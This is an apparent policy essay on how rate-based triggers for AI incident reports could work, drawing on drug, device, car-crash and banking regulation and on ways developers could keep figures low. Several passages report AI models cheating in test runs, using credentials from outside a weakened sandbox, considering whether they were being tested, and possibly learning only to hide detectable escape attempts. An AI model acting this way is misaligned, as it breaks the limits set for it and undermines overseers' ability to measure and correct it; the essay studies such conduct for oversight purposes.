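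No later measurements seem to be public. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new rate. If the rate had stayed at 0.07%, about 630,000 people would have been showing signs by then, 70,000 more than before. In October 2026 the company published figures on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of them chat for over three hours straight, which measures use rather than distress.

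OpenAI may have a longer series internally, but that series can't go back to the beginning unless OpenAI re-examines old conversations. Its investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Hospital records could be used to check the company's figures. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*). They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them, or 0.013%. Of those 28, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). The true number is probably higher, because doctors who don't ask about chatbot use won't record it.

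The 0.013% is the share of psychiatric patients whom a chatbot apparently made worse over more than three years, while the 0.07% is the share of all users with possible symptoms in one week, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Twenty-eight cases in 41 months is less than one a month. A hospital that size would therefore take a very long time to notice even a doubling, and only the developer has enough data to see a change within weeks.

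### Normal is not the same as acceptable

Gomez and colleagues want developers to report abnormal changes in a harm's severity or distribution as well as its rate. A change in distribution might mean that the number of distressed users stays the same but twice as many of them are children. As with banks' fraud losses, a report would be due when the change exceeded a set tolerance.

They think three steps have to come first, in order. Developers and regulators need to agree on categories of harm. Developers then need to monitor those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. The last step is to set a tolerance, which could be a spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period or a fixed level for one kind of harm. If regulators skip the first two steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

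This order seems stricter than necessary. A shared definition is needed to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but OpenAI's March figure can be compared with its February figure as long as OpenAI hasn't changed its own definition. A regulator could start with each company's existing measures and replace them as common definitions become available.

A rise in rare harms is harder to detect, because one developer may have too few cases to show a trend. Public records can't solve this problem. According to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. If the 2025 incidents were spread evenly over ten developers and five kinds of harm, each combination would have about seven. Nobody knows how much of the increase from 2024 came from people reporting more.

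Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, write that standing harms need "acceptable baselines". This phrase conflates the normal level of a harm, which is a measurement, with the acceptable level, which is a political decision. A law should keep them separate. If 0.07% is already too many people, a rule that responds only to increases will still not require a report from a developer whose product has caused harm at that rate since its first day.

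A fixed ceiling would solve that problem, but one is hard to set for psychosis without knowing how many of the 560,000 would have had symptoms anyway. A ceiling is easier to set for sexualised images of children, where the acceptable number is zero. A regulator can start watching for increases before it has set ceilings, as long as it doesn't treat the starting level as approved.

### Setting the alarm

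Suppose a developer normally confirms 20 cases of some harm a week, and use of its product is steady. If the cases are independent, the weekly count will still vary by chance, falling between 11 and 29 in about 97% of weeks.

The simplest rule is to report any week with 34 cases or more, which is about three standard deviations above 20. The chance of reaching 34 when nothing has changed is

$$P(X \ge 34) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{33} \frac{e^{-20}\,20^k}{k!} \approx 0.0027,$$

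or about once in 370 weeks. One false alarm in seven years sounds excellent, but a regulator would be watching many counts. Ten developers with 20 kinds of harm each would produce 200 series, and one of them would set off a false alarm about once a fortnight. That makes 28 needless reports a year, fewer than three per developer, which is probably bearable.

The rule is slow, however. If the true rate rises by half, to 30 a week, each week's count has about a 26% chance of reaching 34. The alarm then takes almost four weeks on average to fire, and about 9% of the time it still hasn't fired after eight weeks. If the rate rises only to 25, the average wait is about 20 weeks.

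One reason for the delay is that the rule looks at each week alone. Suppose the counts over four weeks are 28, 31, 27 and 33. None reaches 34, but the total is 119 when the developer would expect 80, and chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 30,000 tries. A cumulative-sum rule catches this by keeping a running total of the excess:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 24.7).$$

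Here $x_t$ is the week's count and 24.7 is the reference value. The reference value is the rise we want to detect divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the raised rate to the normal rate, $(30-20)/\ln(30/20)$. The total can't go below zero, and the developer reports when it passes a limit, in this case 20.

| Week | Cases | Excess over 24.7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
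| 2 | 31 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 33 | 8.3 | 20.2 |

The alarm fires in week four. In normal times a typical week subtracts almost five from the total, so it keeps returning to zero.

With a limit of 20, the cumulative rule takes about four and a half weeks on average to detect a rise to 30, which is no faster than the single-week rule. But its false alarms are much rarer, at roughly one in 18,000 weeks, so all 200 series would produce fewer than one a year. Lowering the limit to between 10 and 11 would bring false alarms back to about one in 370 weeks and cut the average wait to less than three weeks. Either version makes better use of the same data than the single-week rule does, and a developer could run it in a spreadsheet.

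### Where the textbook numbers fail

All these figures assume that cases are independent, and real ones often aren't. A prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave can spread quickly on social media, and a single fault can make an agent repeat the same mistake for hundreds of customers. If this clumping doubled the variance of the weekly count while the average stayed at 20, the single-week rule would give a false alarm about once in 37 weeks instead of once in 370, and 200 series would produce around 280 needless reports a year. A developer therefore has to measure how much its counts normally vary before anyone picks the alarm level.

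Very large counts cause the opposite problem. If about 560,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week, the standard deviation from chance alone is only about 750. A rule set at three standard deviations would fire on a rise of 0.4%, which a public holiday or a change in the weather could easily cause. Nearly every change would be statistically significant, though hardly any of them would be worth reporting. The trigger therefore also needs a minimum size and duration, such as a rise of at least 20% that lasts two weeks.

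The developer also needs time to measure the baseline. After eight weeks of data, its estimate of 20 cases a week could easily be off by three in either direction. After half a year, the estimate would probably be within two of the true rate.

### The drug rule that the US abandoned

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once used a rate trigger for drug companies, explained in its *New drug and antibiotic regulations part 2*. Companies had 15 working days to report any significant increase in the frequency of a serious side effect that was already known. They had to review the frequencies at least as often as they filed their periodic reports. FDA planned guidance that would take account of how much people used the drug, measured for instance by total prescriptions.

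Under the test, a company checked whether the number of reports, adjusted for use, had doubled since the previous period. FDA hoped this would reveal problems that clinical trials had missed, such as doctors giving a drug to sicker patients or at higher doses.

FDA revoked the rule in 1997. Its *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997) explains that the reports had rarely led to regulatory action, and that in each case where they had helped, other required reports could have revealed the same problem. FDA also considered the rates unreliable. Doctors didn't report every reaction, or reported it months late. Companies estimated the number of patients from sales or production, but patients might take a drug long after the company had sold it. The underlying illness or another medicine could also have caused a reported reaction.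 All five comments FDA received supported the change. FDA expected to learn of rising frequencies from periodic reports instead, in line with new international guidelines.

This is the best evidence against a rate trigger, since a regulator tried one and gave it up. But much of the evidence concerns poor data, and an AI developer's data could be better. The developer knows how many conversations took place yesterday and can search them without waiting for a doctor to report a problem. The developer would still struggle to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

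The doubling test was also poorly designed, whatever the quality of the data. If a side effect normally led to two reports a quarter, the count would at least double by chance in about a fifth of quarters. A rate that rose by 40% every quarter would almost quadruple in a year without ever doubling from one quarter to the next. FDA didn't mention either flaw, but these flaws may have contributed to the rule's poor record.

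FDA's point about other reports applies more directly to AI. If developers had to file detailed figures every month, a separate report of an increase would reach the regulator only a few weeks sooner. It would save much more time under a law like California's on companion chatbots, which requires operators to file only once a year.

### The European alternatives

Article 88 of the EU's medical device regulation, which is still in force, avoids the worst problems with the American test. It uses a comparison level fixed in advance, so a slow rise eventually triggers a report. Its condition about benefit and risk keeps trivial changes in large counts from triggering reports.

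But the manufacturer chooses the method. Given the weekly counts in the table above, a company using the single-week rule would have nothing to report, while one using the cumulative rule would have to report in week four. Article 88 also sets no deadline in days.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets fixed thresholds rather than letting companies choose their own. Besides the thresholds for the number of clients affected, Gomez and colleagues list a duration of more than 24 hours, an effect on at least two member states and a cost above €100,000. These thresholds are easy to check, but none involves a baseline.

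| | US drug rule, revoked in 1997 | Article 88 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company compares | Rate of reports with the previous period | Frequency or severity with the expected level | Size of an incident with fixed limits |
| Who sets the number | The regulator | The manufacturer | The EU |
| Would it catch a slow rise? | Not if each step is less than a doubling | Yes, eventually | Only if related incidents add up |

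DORA's rule on grouping failures with the same root cause is the more useful part for AI. If the same software fault causes five failures, each affecting a different 3% of a bank's clients, none passes the 10% limit alone, but together they affect 15%. An AI law could copy this rule for faults with an identifiable cause, such as an agent that misreads a particular command and deletes files. The rule wouldn't help with psychosis among chatbot users, because nobody can identify a single cause.

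### Rates for AI agents

Most published figures on misbehaving agents come from tests. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic has tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox (an enclosed environment for running software) that had been deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

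The 3.1% rate of sandbox breakouts for Mythos 5.2 can't be assumed to hold for customers' tasks, because testers choose situations in which a model is likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, says that the company built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The UK AI Security Institute also found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, which may have affected how it behaved.

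Tests might still show whether a rate has gone up or down. The OpenAI post from October 2025 allows a rough check, because it gives test results for an update to GPT-5 alongside estimates of how the same update changed the model's behaviour with real users:

| Kind of conversation | Poor responses in tests, before and after | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
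| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests got the direction right all three times but overstated two of the improvements. Three comparisons by the company that made the product are weak evidence, but they suggest that a worse test result is a good reason to check the data from real use and can't replace that data.

The real rate also depends on what people ask an agent to do. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day, and one in 10,000 gives it an opportunity to use a password it shouldn't. If it takes 3% of those opportunities, there will be three incidents a day. Then businesses start using the agent to manage their servers, and one task in 1,000 gives it that opportunity. Now there are 30 incidents a day, although the model is the same and would score the same on any test. The developer should report the rise,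 since ten times as many customers have a problem, and explain that a change in use caused it.

Counting incidents raises the clumping problem again. The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions came from ten evaluation runs, so the total depends on whether one counts actions or runs. Runs are the better unit for a statistical alarm, because several actions in one run probably have the same cause. The number of actions still belongs in the report as a measure of severity.

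### Keeping a baseline when the model changes

If a baseline should use half a year of data and developers replace their models more often than that, a baseline for each model would never be ready in time. Starting a new baseline with each model would also let the most important changes go unreported. If a developer replaced a model that misbehaved in 3% of some kind of task with one that misbehaved in 39%, the new baseline would be 39% and the developer wouldn't have to report anything.

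Each product, such as ChatGPT or a coding agent, should therefore have its own baseline, which carries over from one model to the next. The baseline should move down when the rate falls and stays down. Otherwise a developer that had improved from 39% to 3% could let the rate climb back to 38% without having to report it. Raising the baseline should require the regulator's agreement.

A gradual release gives a quicker and cleaner comparison. Suppose the old version of an agent does something forbidden in 20 of every 100,000 tasks, and the developer gives the new version a random 5% of its 10 million weekly tasks. At the old rate, the new version would produce about 100 cases in the first week. If its true rate is 30 per 100,000, it will produce about 150, which is five standard deviations above the expected number. Both versions face the same holidays, news and customers, so these can't explain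 the difference. The developer could report the increase before giving the new version the other 95% of tasks.

A trigger based on a rise above the normal rate only works for misbehaviour that is reasonably common. If the old version of an agent did something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, the new version would be expected to do it once every 20 weeks at that rate. The developer should report the first case rather than wait for a second one.

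### When a rise should count

A rise above the normal rate should trigger a report for harms that are always present and common enough to count every week. None of the other three measures suits a constantly present harm, and the statistics are simple enough to write into a regulation. FDA's experience suggests using this trigger only where the developer has direct data and the regulator wouldn't otherwise see the figures for months.

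Unlike under Article 88, the regulator should choose the method and the alarm level. It should do so after the developer has filed several months of figures showing how much the count normally varies. A cumulative rule with a minimum size would be a sensible default. Once the rule is triggered, the developer should have a few days to report and perhaps a few weeks more to explain the cause. The first report shouldn't wait for the explanation, because increases caused by exam season and by a bad update may look identical at first.

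For chatbots, the choice of rate matters a great deal. The share of users with signs of psychosis depends partly on who uses ChatGPT, so it could rise in a recession even if the product didn't change. The share of conversations in which the model responds badly, for example by agreeing with a delusion, is a better measure of the model's behavior and should change within days of a faulty update. OpenAI evidently estimates something close to this share in real use, because it reported that its 2025 update had cut poor responses by 65%. However, it published only the size of the fall, and a regulator would need the rate itself.

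## How could developers avoid a trigger, and what would stop them?

Whichever measure a law uses, the developer will usually calculate it from data that nobody else has. The developer can then avoid a trigger in three ways: by calculating the number so that it stays low, by not collecting the information, or by staying silent when it knows it has to report. These failures need different remedies. For example, an auditor who checks a developer's arithmetic won't discover harms that the developer never looked for.

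### Keeping the number low

The denominator of the incident rate is probably the easiest thing to change. Suppose an agent carries out 2 million tasks a week and does something forbidden in 400 of them, or 20 per 100,000. Incidents then double to 800, but the developer has also started counting each step of a task as a task, and the average task has four steps. The rate is now 800 in 8 million, or 10 per 100,000, which is half what it was. A developer could also lower the rate unintentionally. For example, a new feature that summarises every incoming email would add millions of harmless tasks.

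Tesla's public claims about its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, show how much such choices matter. Drawing partly on a Reuters investigation, two US senators objected in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an air bag deployed with a broader category of national crashes, those in which a vehicle was towed. Tesla had also compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. And it counted a crash only if the system had been on in the five seconds beforehand, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds, so Tesla would leave out a crash that happened ten seconds after the driver took over. None of these choices required a false figure. The senators are critics of the company, however, and Tesla made these claims to the public rather than in regulatory filings.

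A company can also file a harm under a less serious category. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani and colleagues, 2021) studied this in FDA's database on medical devices. FDA requires a report to be filed as a death if the device may have contributed to one, or if nobody knows the cause. The researchers used software to search reports from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", then read a random sample of 1,000 that had not been filed as deaths. In 23% of them the patient had died. That rate implies about 31,500 such reports in total, or 17% of all the deaths the researchers identified. The category matters because FDA routinely reviews in full only the reports filed as deaths.

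An FDA spokesperson replied that a word like "death" in a report doesn't automatically make it a death report, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. A patient with a pacemaker can die of something unrelated, so some of the 23% may have been in the right category. Reports can also be wrongly classed as deaths. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found only two death reports among those it examined on AI-based devices, and neither death was related to the device.

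Neither study shows how much misfiling was deliberate. In other cases, some clearly was. Car makers' staff wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire", and *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. A chatbot developer would have more latitude to misclassify problems than these companies had. It could record a conversation that encouraged self-harm as dark fiction, and an honest reviewer might agree.

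Developers can avoid a trigger by splitting a problem across products or periods if the rule counts each one separately. Suppose a developer must file a report when a harm reaches 50 cases in a calendar quarter. A fault that causes 40 cases in late March and 40 in early April would not trigger a report. If the rule also counts each product separately, neither would a fault that causes 30 cases each in the developer's chatbot, coding agent and image generator. Schwab and colleagues found that the rules they studied had no way to add up related incidents that each fall below a threshold. A rule can close these gaps by counting cases over any 90 days, and by underlying model as well as by product.

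A developer may also stop just short of the line. If the line is 30 per 100,000, a figure of 29.6 leaves it with nothing to report, and someone will be tempted to look again at a few borderline cases when the first count comes to 30.2. A regulator can spot this if it sees all the figures. Suppose that across many developers and months, 20 readings fall just below the line and only four just above it. If both sides were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. High readings are somewhat rarer than low ones, so the test isn't exact, but it tells officials where to look. (Stopping short can also be what the regulator wants. A developer that halts an update when the rate reaches 28 has avoided a report honestly.)

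If a trigger counts misbehaving agents, a developer that wants fewer reports can also train its models against every attempt it detects to break out of their test environments. The count would fall whether this taught the models not to try or only to avoid the kinds of attempt that the developer can see.

### Not looking

Most reporting duties begin when a company learns something. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery. The deadline in H.R. 9477, the U.S. House bill on AI incidents, runs from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has something to report.

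Suppose two developers each have ten serious faults in their models. One monitors its models closely and reports the nine faults it finds, while the other finds and reports only two. Both have obeyed the law, but the careful developer has spent more, looks worse to officials and holds more documents that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand. The words "reasonably believes" stop a developer from waiting for certainty, but they don't seem to cover a fault it would have found if it had looked.

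Medicine has the best figures on how much can go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug. These figures presumably reflect busy doctors more than secretive companies, so they show how weak a reporting system is when the people who see the harm have little reason to report it.

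The variation between studies may be a bigger problem than the median. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. Each report represents between five and six reactions at the lower rate and 50 at the higher one, so two products with the same number of reports could differ ninefold in how many reactions they cause.

A law can treat a company as knowing what it should have known. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does this, holding firms to what they would have learned by checking complaints with due care. For AI, officials and developers would argue afterwards about what a reasonable developer would have found, because nobody has settled how much monitoring is reasonable. A rule requiring specific kinds of monitoring would be clearer. The EU's Code of Practice, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies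 on safety, tells signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other developers a clear way to report incidents. A company that follows it can't easily claim it didn't know about a problem reported in the news. Finding harms that appear only in the company's own logs would require a separate duty, such as the random sampling of conversations described earlier.

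### Crash reports for automated driving

NHTSA has tried to address the problem of ignorance by broadly defining what counts as knowing about a crash. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that still needs a supervising driver, was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty begins when the company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that notice means information from any source in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, about a crash that happened or allegedly happened. The information counts even if the company hasn't verified it, so a company can't delay a report by investigating first.

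NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025:

- It dropped the one-day deadline that had applied to some crashes. The most serious are now due within five days and the rest monthly.
- It set a damage threshold of $1,000 for minor crashes of automated vehicles, unless the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved.
- Companies no longer have to file a monthly return when they have no crashes to report.
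- Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information.

NHTSA now expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on about 9,600 reports and updates, down from an estimated 31,319 hours under the earlier version. But a company must now judge whether damage is "reasonably expected" to exceed $1,000, the kind of judgement NHTSA chose not to leave to car makers in 2002. When a company files nothing, NHTSA can also no longer assume there was nothing to report, because the company's reporting system may be broken.

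In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, lists more than 100 possibly late reports. NHTSA asked Tesla for a history of its system outages and asked how it treated complaints and lawsuits that its own vehicle data didn't support. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered.

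An outsider can't tell from a late report whether the company failed to notice the crash or noticed it and said nothing. NHTSA therefore asked when a Tesla employee first learned of certain crashes. In some of the reports, Tesla said it learned of the crash from an employee's word of mouth or from the National Transportation Safety Board, so its automatic system evidently wasn't enough by itself.

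Automatically collected data can also be missing in the worst cases. The senators' letter notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have sent the data to Tesla. An AI agent that wipes a server could similarly erase the record of what it did. A developer should therefore have to count an incident that a customer describes, even if the developer's own logs contain no record of it.

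NHTSA has refused requests to collect mileage or reports of near misses, and to require outside verification of each report. It says the order is an early-warning system for finding defects, not a basis for comparing companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Verification would delay reports while the evidence was fresh. These are sensible reasons for an event trigger, but a rate trigger needs a denominator such as mileage.

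### Knowing and not reporting

Makers of medical devices normally have 30 days to tell FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports that FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Researchers compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which FDA received the report:

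| When FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were certainly late, including 1,004 about deaths. BMJ Group's figure of over 1.2 million is reached only by including reports without usable dates. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky. Because the manufacturer supplies the starting date, a company can make a late report appear on time by giving a false one.

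Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers suggested that more active enforcement by FDA could deter late reporting. FDA could start with those three manufacturers.

Becton Dickinson, one of the three, said that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). If so, the company looked late because it had searched its old records, and a fine for each late report would have discouraged it from searching. The better rule is to punish a company heavily when it withholds what it knows, as Honda did with death and injury claims for 11 years, and lightly when it finds old problems by searching its own records and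 reports them promptly.

Where no law applies, a developer can stay silent without breaking any rule. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked whether developers had promised to notify governments of dangerous models. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body when a model needed more protection than the second-lowest of Anthropic's levels, and Google said it would "aim to share" information about serious unmitigated risks. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

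### When fines produce too many reports

Heavy penalties for failing to report can instead lead companies to report too much. US banks must report transactions that look like money laundering. They can face large fines for missing one, but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives them.

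The economist Előd Takáts (2007) explained the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, a bank sees signs that a transaction may be criminal but can't be sure. The government can't see those signs, so it relies on the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. It fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that seem less and less suspicious. If it ends up reporting everything, the government learns as little as if the bank had reported nothing.

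Suppose a report costs a bank $1,000. The bank has 100 transactions with a 30% chance of being criminal, 900 with a 2% chance and 9,000 with a chance of one in 3,000. It will report a transaction when the chance multiplied by the fine exceeds $1,000. Officials have time to investigate 100 reports, and can't tell the strong ones from the weak:

| Fine for missing a crime | Bank reports when the chance is above | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes that officials find |
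|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 48 | about 5 |
| $10 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 51 | 0 or 1 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports nearly everything, so the government has nearly every crime in its files but can find almost none of them. The bank also has little reason to pay for careful monitoring.

Takáts found that US experience fitted the model. Banks filed many more reports as penalties increased, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things could have reduced prosecutions, so this isn't proof. He proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $9,000 fee with the $100,000 fine would bring the bank's threshold back to 10%.

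Some AI bills could create the same incentive to over-report. H.R. 9477 allows fines of up to $2 million a day, or $60 million for a 30-day month. If a report cost $10,000, a developer that expected to be fined $60 million for not filing would file whenever it thought there was more than about a one in 6,000 chance that officials would later call a capability "material". Most fines would be far smaller, though, and a handful of developers can't produce millions of reports, so AI regulators probably wouldn't be overwhelmed as banking regulators are.

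A numerical trigger reduces the incentive to over-report. If a rule requires a report at 30 cases per 100,000, a developer with 12 per 100,000 has no reason to file defensively, because nobody can later claim that it exceeded the threshold. The incentive is strongest where a rule depends on judgement, and an AI law can't avoid relying on judgement entirely.

### What each remedy costs

Fixing definitions in regulation makes it harder for developers to avoid a trigger by changing the denominator or the categories. A regulator could specify that a task begins with a person's request and ends when the agent stops, however many steps it takes. But fixed definitions go out of date, and a developer might have to keep counting something that no longer describes how people use its product. Changing a definition at most once a year, and counting under both the old and new versions for a time, would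 keep the series usable.

Developers should also file the raw counts behind each rate. An official who saw tasks rise from 2 million to 8 million in a week, while the number of customers stayed flat, would know to ask about the denominator. This adds little work for developers, who already need the counts to calculate the rate. The regulator needs staff to read the counts, and it has to decide what developers may keep confidential. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA limits what companies may claim as confidential under the order, but a developer of a new AI product might have better grounds for hiding how many people use it.

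Random audits are the main defence against reclassification. An auditor could check 200 conversations drawn at random from all those a developer had marked as harmless. If 2% of all those labels were wrong, the auditor would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.2% were wrong, the chance would fall to 33%, and the auditor would need to check about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance. Even if the developer removed names first, these audits would reduce users' privacy, because someone outside the company would read their conversations.

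Audits deter false reporting only if the penalties are large enough. If a false return saves a company $10 million and the regulator audits one return in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small. Regulators could instead audit more often, which is realistic because there are so few large developers. More frequent audits would also avoid the problem Takáts identified, that large fines lead to excessive reporting, provided that the largest fines are for false figures and not for honest errors of judgement.

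Comparing a developer's reports with outside sources can reveal what the developer missed as well as what it hid. NHTSA checks crash reports against police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints. Suppose hospitals and journalists independently identify 50 people harmed by a chatbot, and the developer's reports include 20 of them. The developer is catching perhaps 40% of cases, and probably fewer, because cases that reach a hospital or a newspaper are also easier for the developer to notice. The check costs little, but it covers only harms that leave traces elsewhere, and no outside body attends a harmful conversation the way police attend a serious car crash.

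Employees often know which figures are misleading, and protecting them would add little to a regulator's work beyond sorting good tips from bad ones. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they disclose certain catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who revealed that her employer had redefined "task" to hide a rise in deleted files might not qualify. Neither H.R. 9477 nor the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, protects whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's reporting channel accepts reports from the public, but an employee who used it could lose her job. Whistleblower protection should cover disclosures about any false or misleading safety figures.

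Developers might also report more willingly if they received safety information in return. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only developers that contribute such information should receive other developers' information. A company would then learn of flaws that its own model might share. However, the developer with the best monitoring would learn least from its rivals, and a developer could submit trivial reports to qualify. Such an exchange seems more useful as an addition to a legal duty to report than as a substitute for one.

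### The legal shield in H.R. 9477

Companies may withhold reports because they fear that someone will use them in court. H.R. 9477 goes a long way to remove that fear. Nobody could use a report, or material created only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. The bill makes three exceptions:

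- agencies can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety;
- the Commerce Department can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself;
- people remain liable for what they did if someone can prove it with information obtained independently of the report.

The objection is that the shield would also protect misconduct. Suppose a developer's engineers warn by email in March that an agent is breaking into customers' systems. Executives release it anyway, and in June the company describes all of this in its report. Neither a state attorney general nor the customers could build a case on that report. The engineers' emails wouldn't be protected, since nobody wrote them for the report. But the customers might never learn that the emails existed, because the bill also exempts reports from public-records laws. Any government that brought a case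 would have to show that its evidence came from outside the report.

The third exception addresses part of this, and without any shield the company might not have reported the problem at all. The bill also lets Commerce demand documents and testimony, though only to check compliance with the reporting duty. Still, the shield is broader than it needs to be. Under a narrower shield in US aviation, pilots who voluntarily report safety problems can avoid penalties for unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect a developer that reported promptly and fully, unless it had knowingly caused the danger or hidden it.

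Routine figures need even less protection. A return showing 35 cases per 100,000 isn't an admission of fault, and officials have to be able to act on it. Read literally, the ban on using information "to regulate" could stop Commerce from using a developer's own figures to tighten that developer's alarm level, unless the public-safety exception applied. Congress could avoid a dispute over this wording by protecting only the developer's explanation of what went wrong.

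### Assessors inside the companies

Another remedy is to have outsiders work inside AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues compared with the FRONTIER Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Someone inside a company can notice problems that wouldn't appear in any report filed with a regulator, such as a monitoring system that staff have switched off or a category that everybody avoids using. An assessor who worked at several companies could also tell whether the same figure means the same thing at each.

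Large US banks already have government examiners working inside them, and a bank can't end their visits or limit what they examine. An assessor that an AI developer invites in would be in a weaker position, because it would depend on the developer for access and might hesitate to embarrass it. The developer could also insist on redacting what the assessor published. A few assessors also couldn't check every count that a large developer produces.

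A law could fix some of this by letting assessors give the regulator an unredacted version and by requiring the regulator's consent before a company dismisses them. It could also require assessors to check the specific figures that trigger reports. Each additional insider could leak model weights or trade secrets, so a company that asked for some limits would have a reason beyond self-interest.

### Which measures are easiest to manipulate?

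| Measure | Easiest way to keep it low | Best check | How easy to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Use a weak test set-up | Have an outsider repeat the test | Moderately |
| Misuse count | Search less | Plant test cases, and have outsiders label random samples | Very |
| Complaint volume | Make the complaint form hard to find | Compare with complaints made elsewhere | Moderately |
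| Claims of death or serious injury | Leave claims out of the return | Compare with court records and ask claimants | Hardly |
| Rise above the normal rate | Inflate the baseline | Inspect older data and test detection regularly | As easily as the count behind it, or more so |

Misuse counts are the easiest trigger to avoid, because a developer can lower them by cutting its monitoring budget, without lying or breaking a rule. Sampled prevalence is harder to lower, as long as someone other than the developer draws the sample and checks the labels. A developer can easily depress a capability score on the day of the test, but an outsider with access to the model can run the test again later, which isn't possible with past conversations with the public.

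Developers don't control the people who complain. If a company makes its complaint form hard to find, angry users may go to a regulator or a newspaper instead. Someone who has hired a lawyer over a death is unlikely to drop the matter, so it is fairly easy to prove that a company failed to report a claim, as it was with Honda once the company admitted its omissions.

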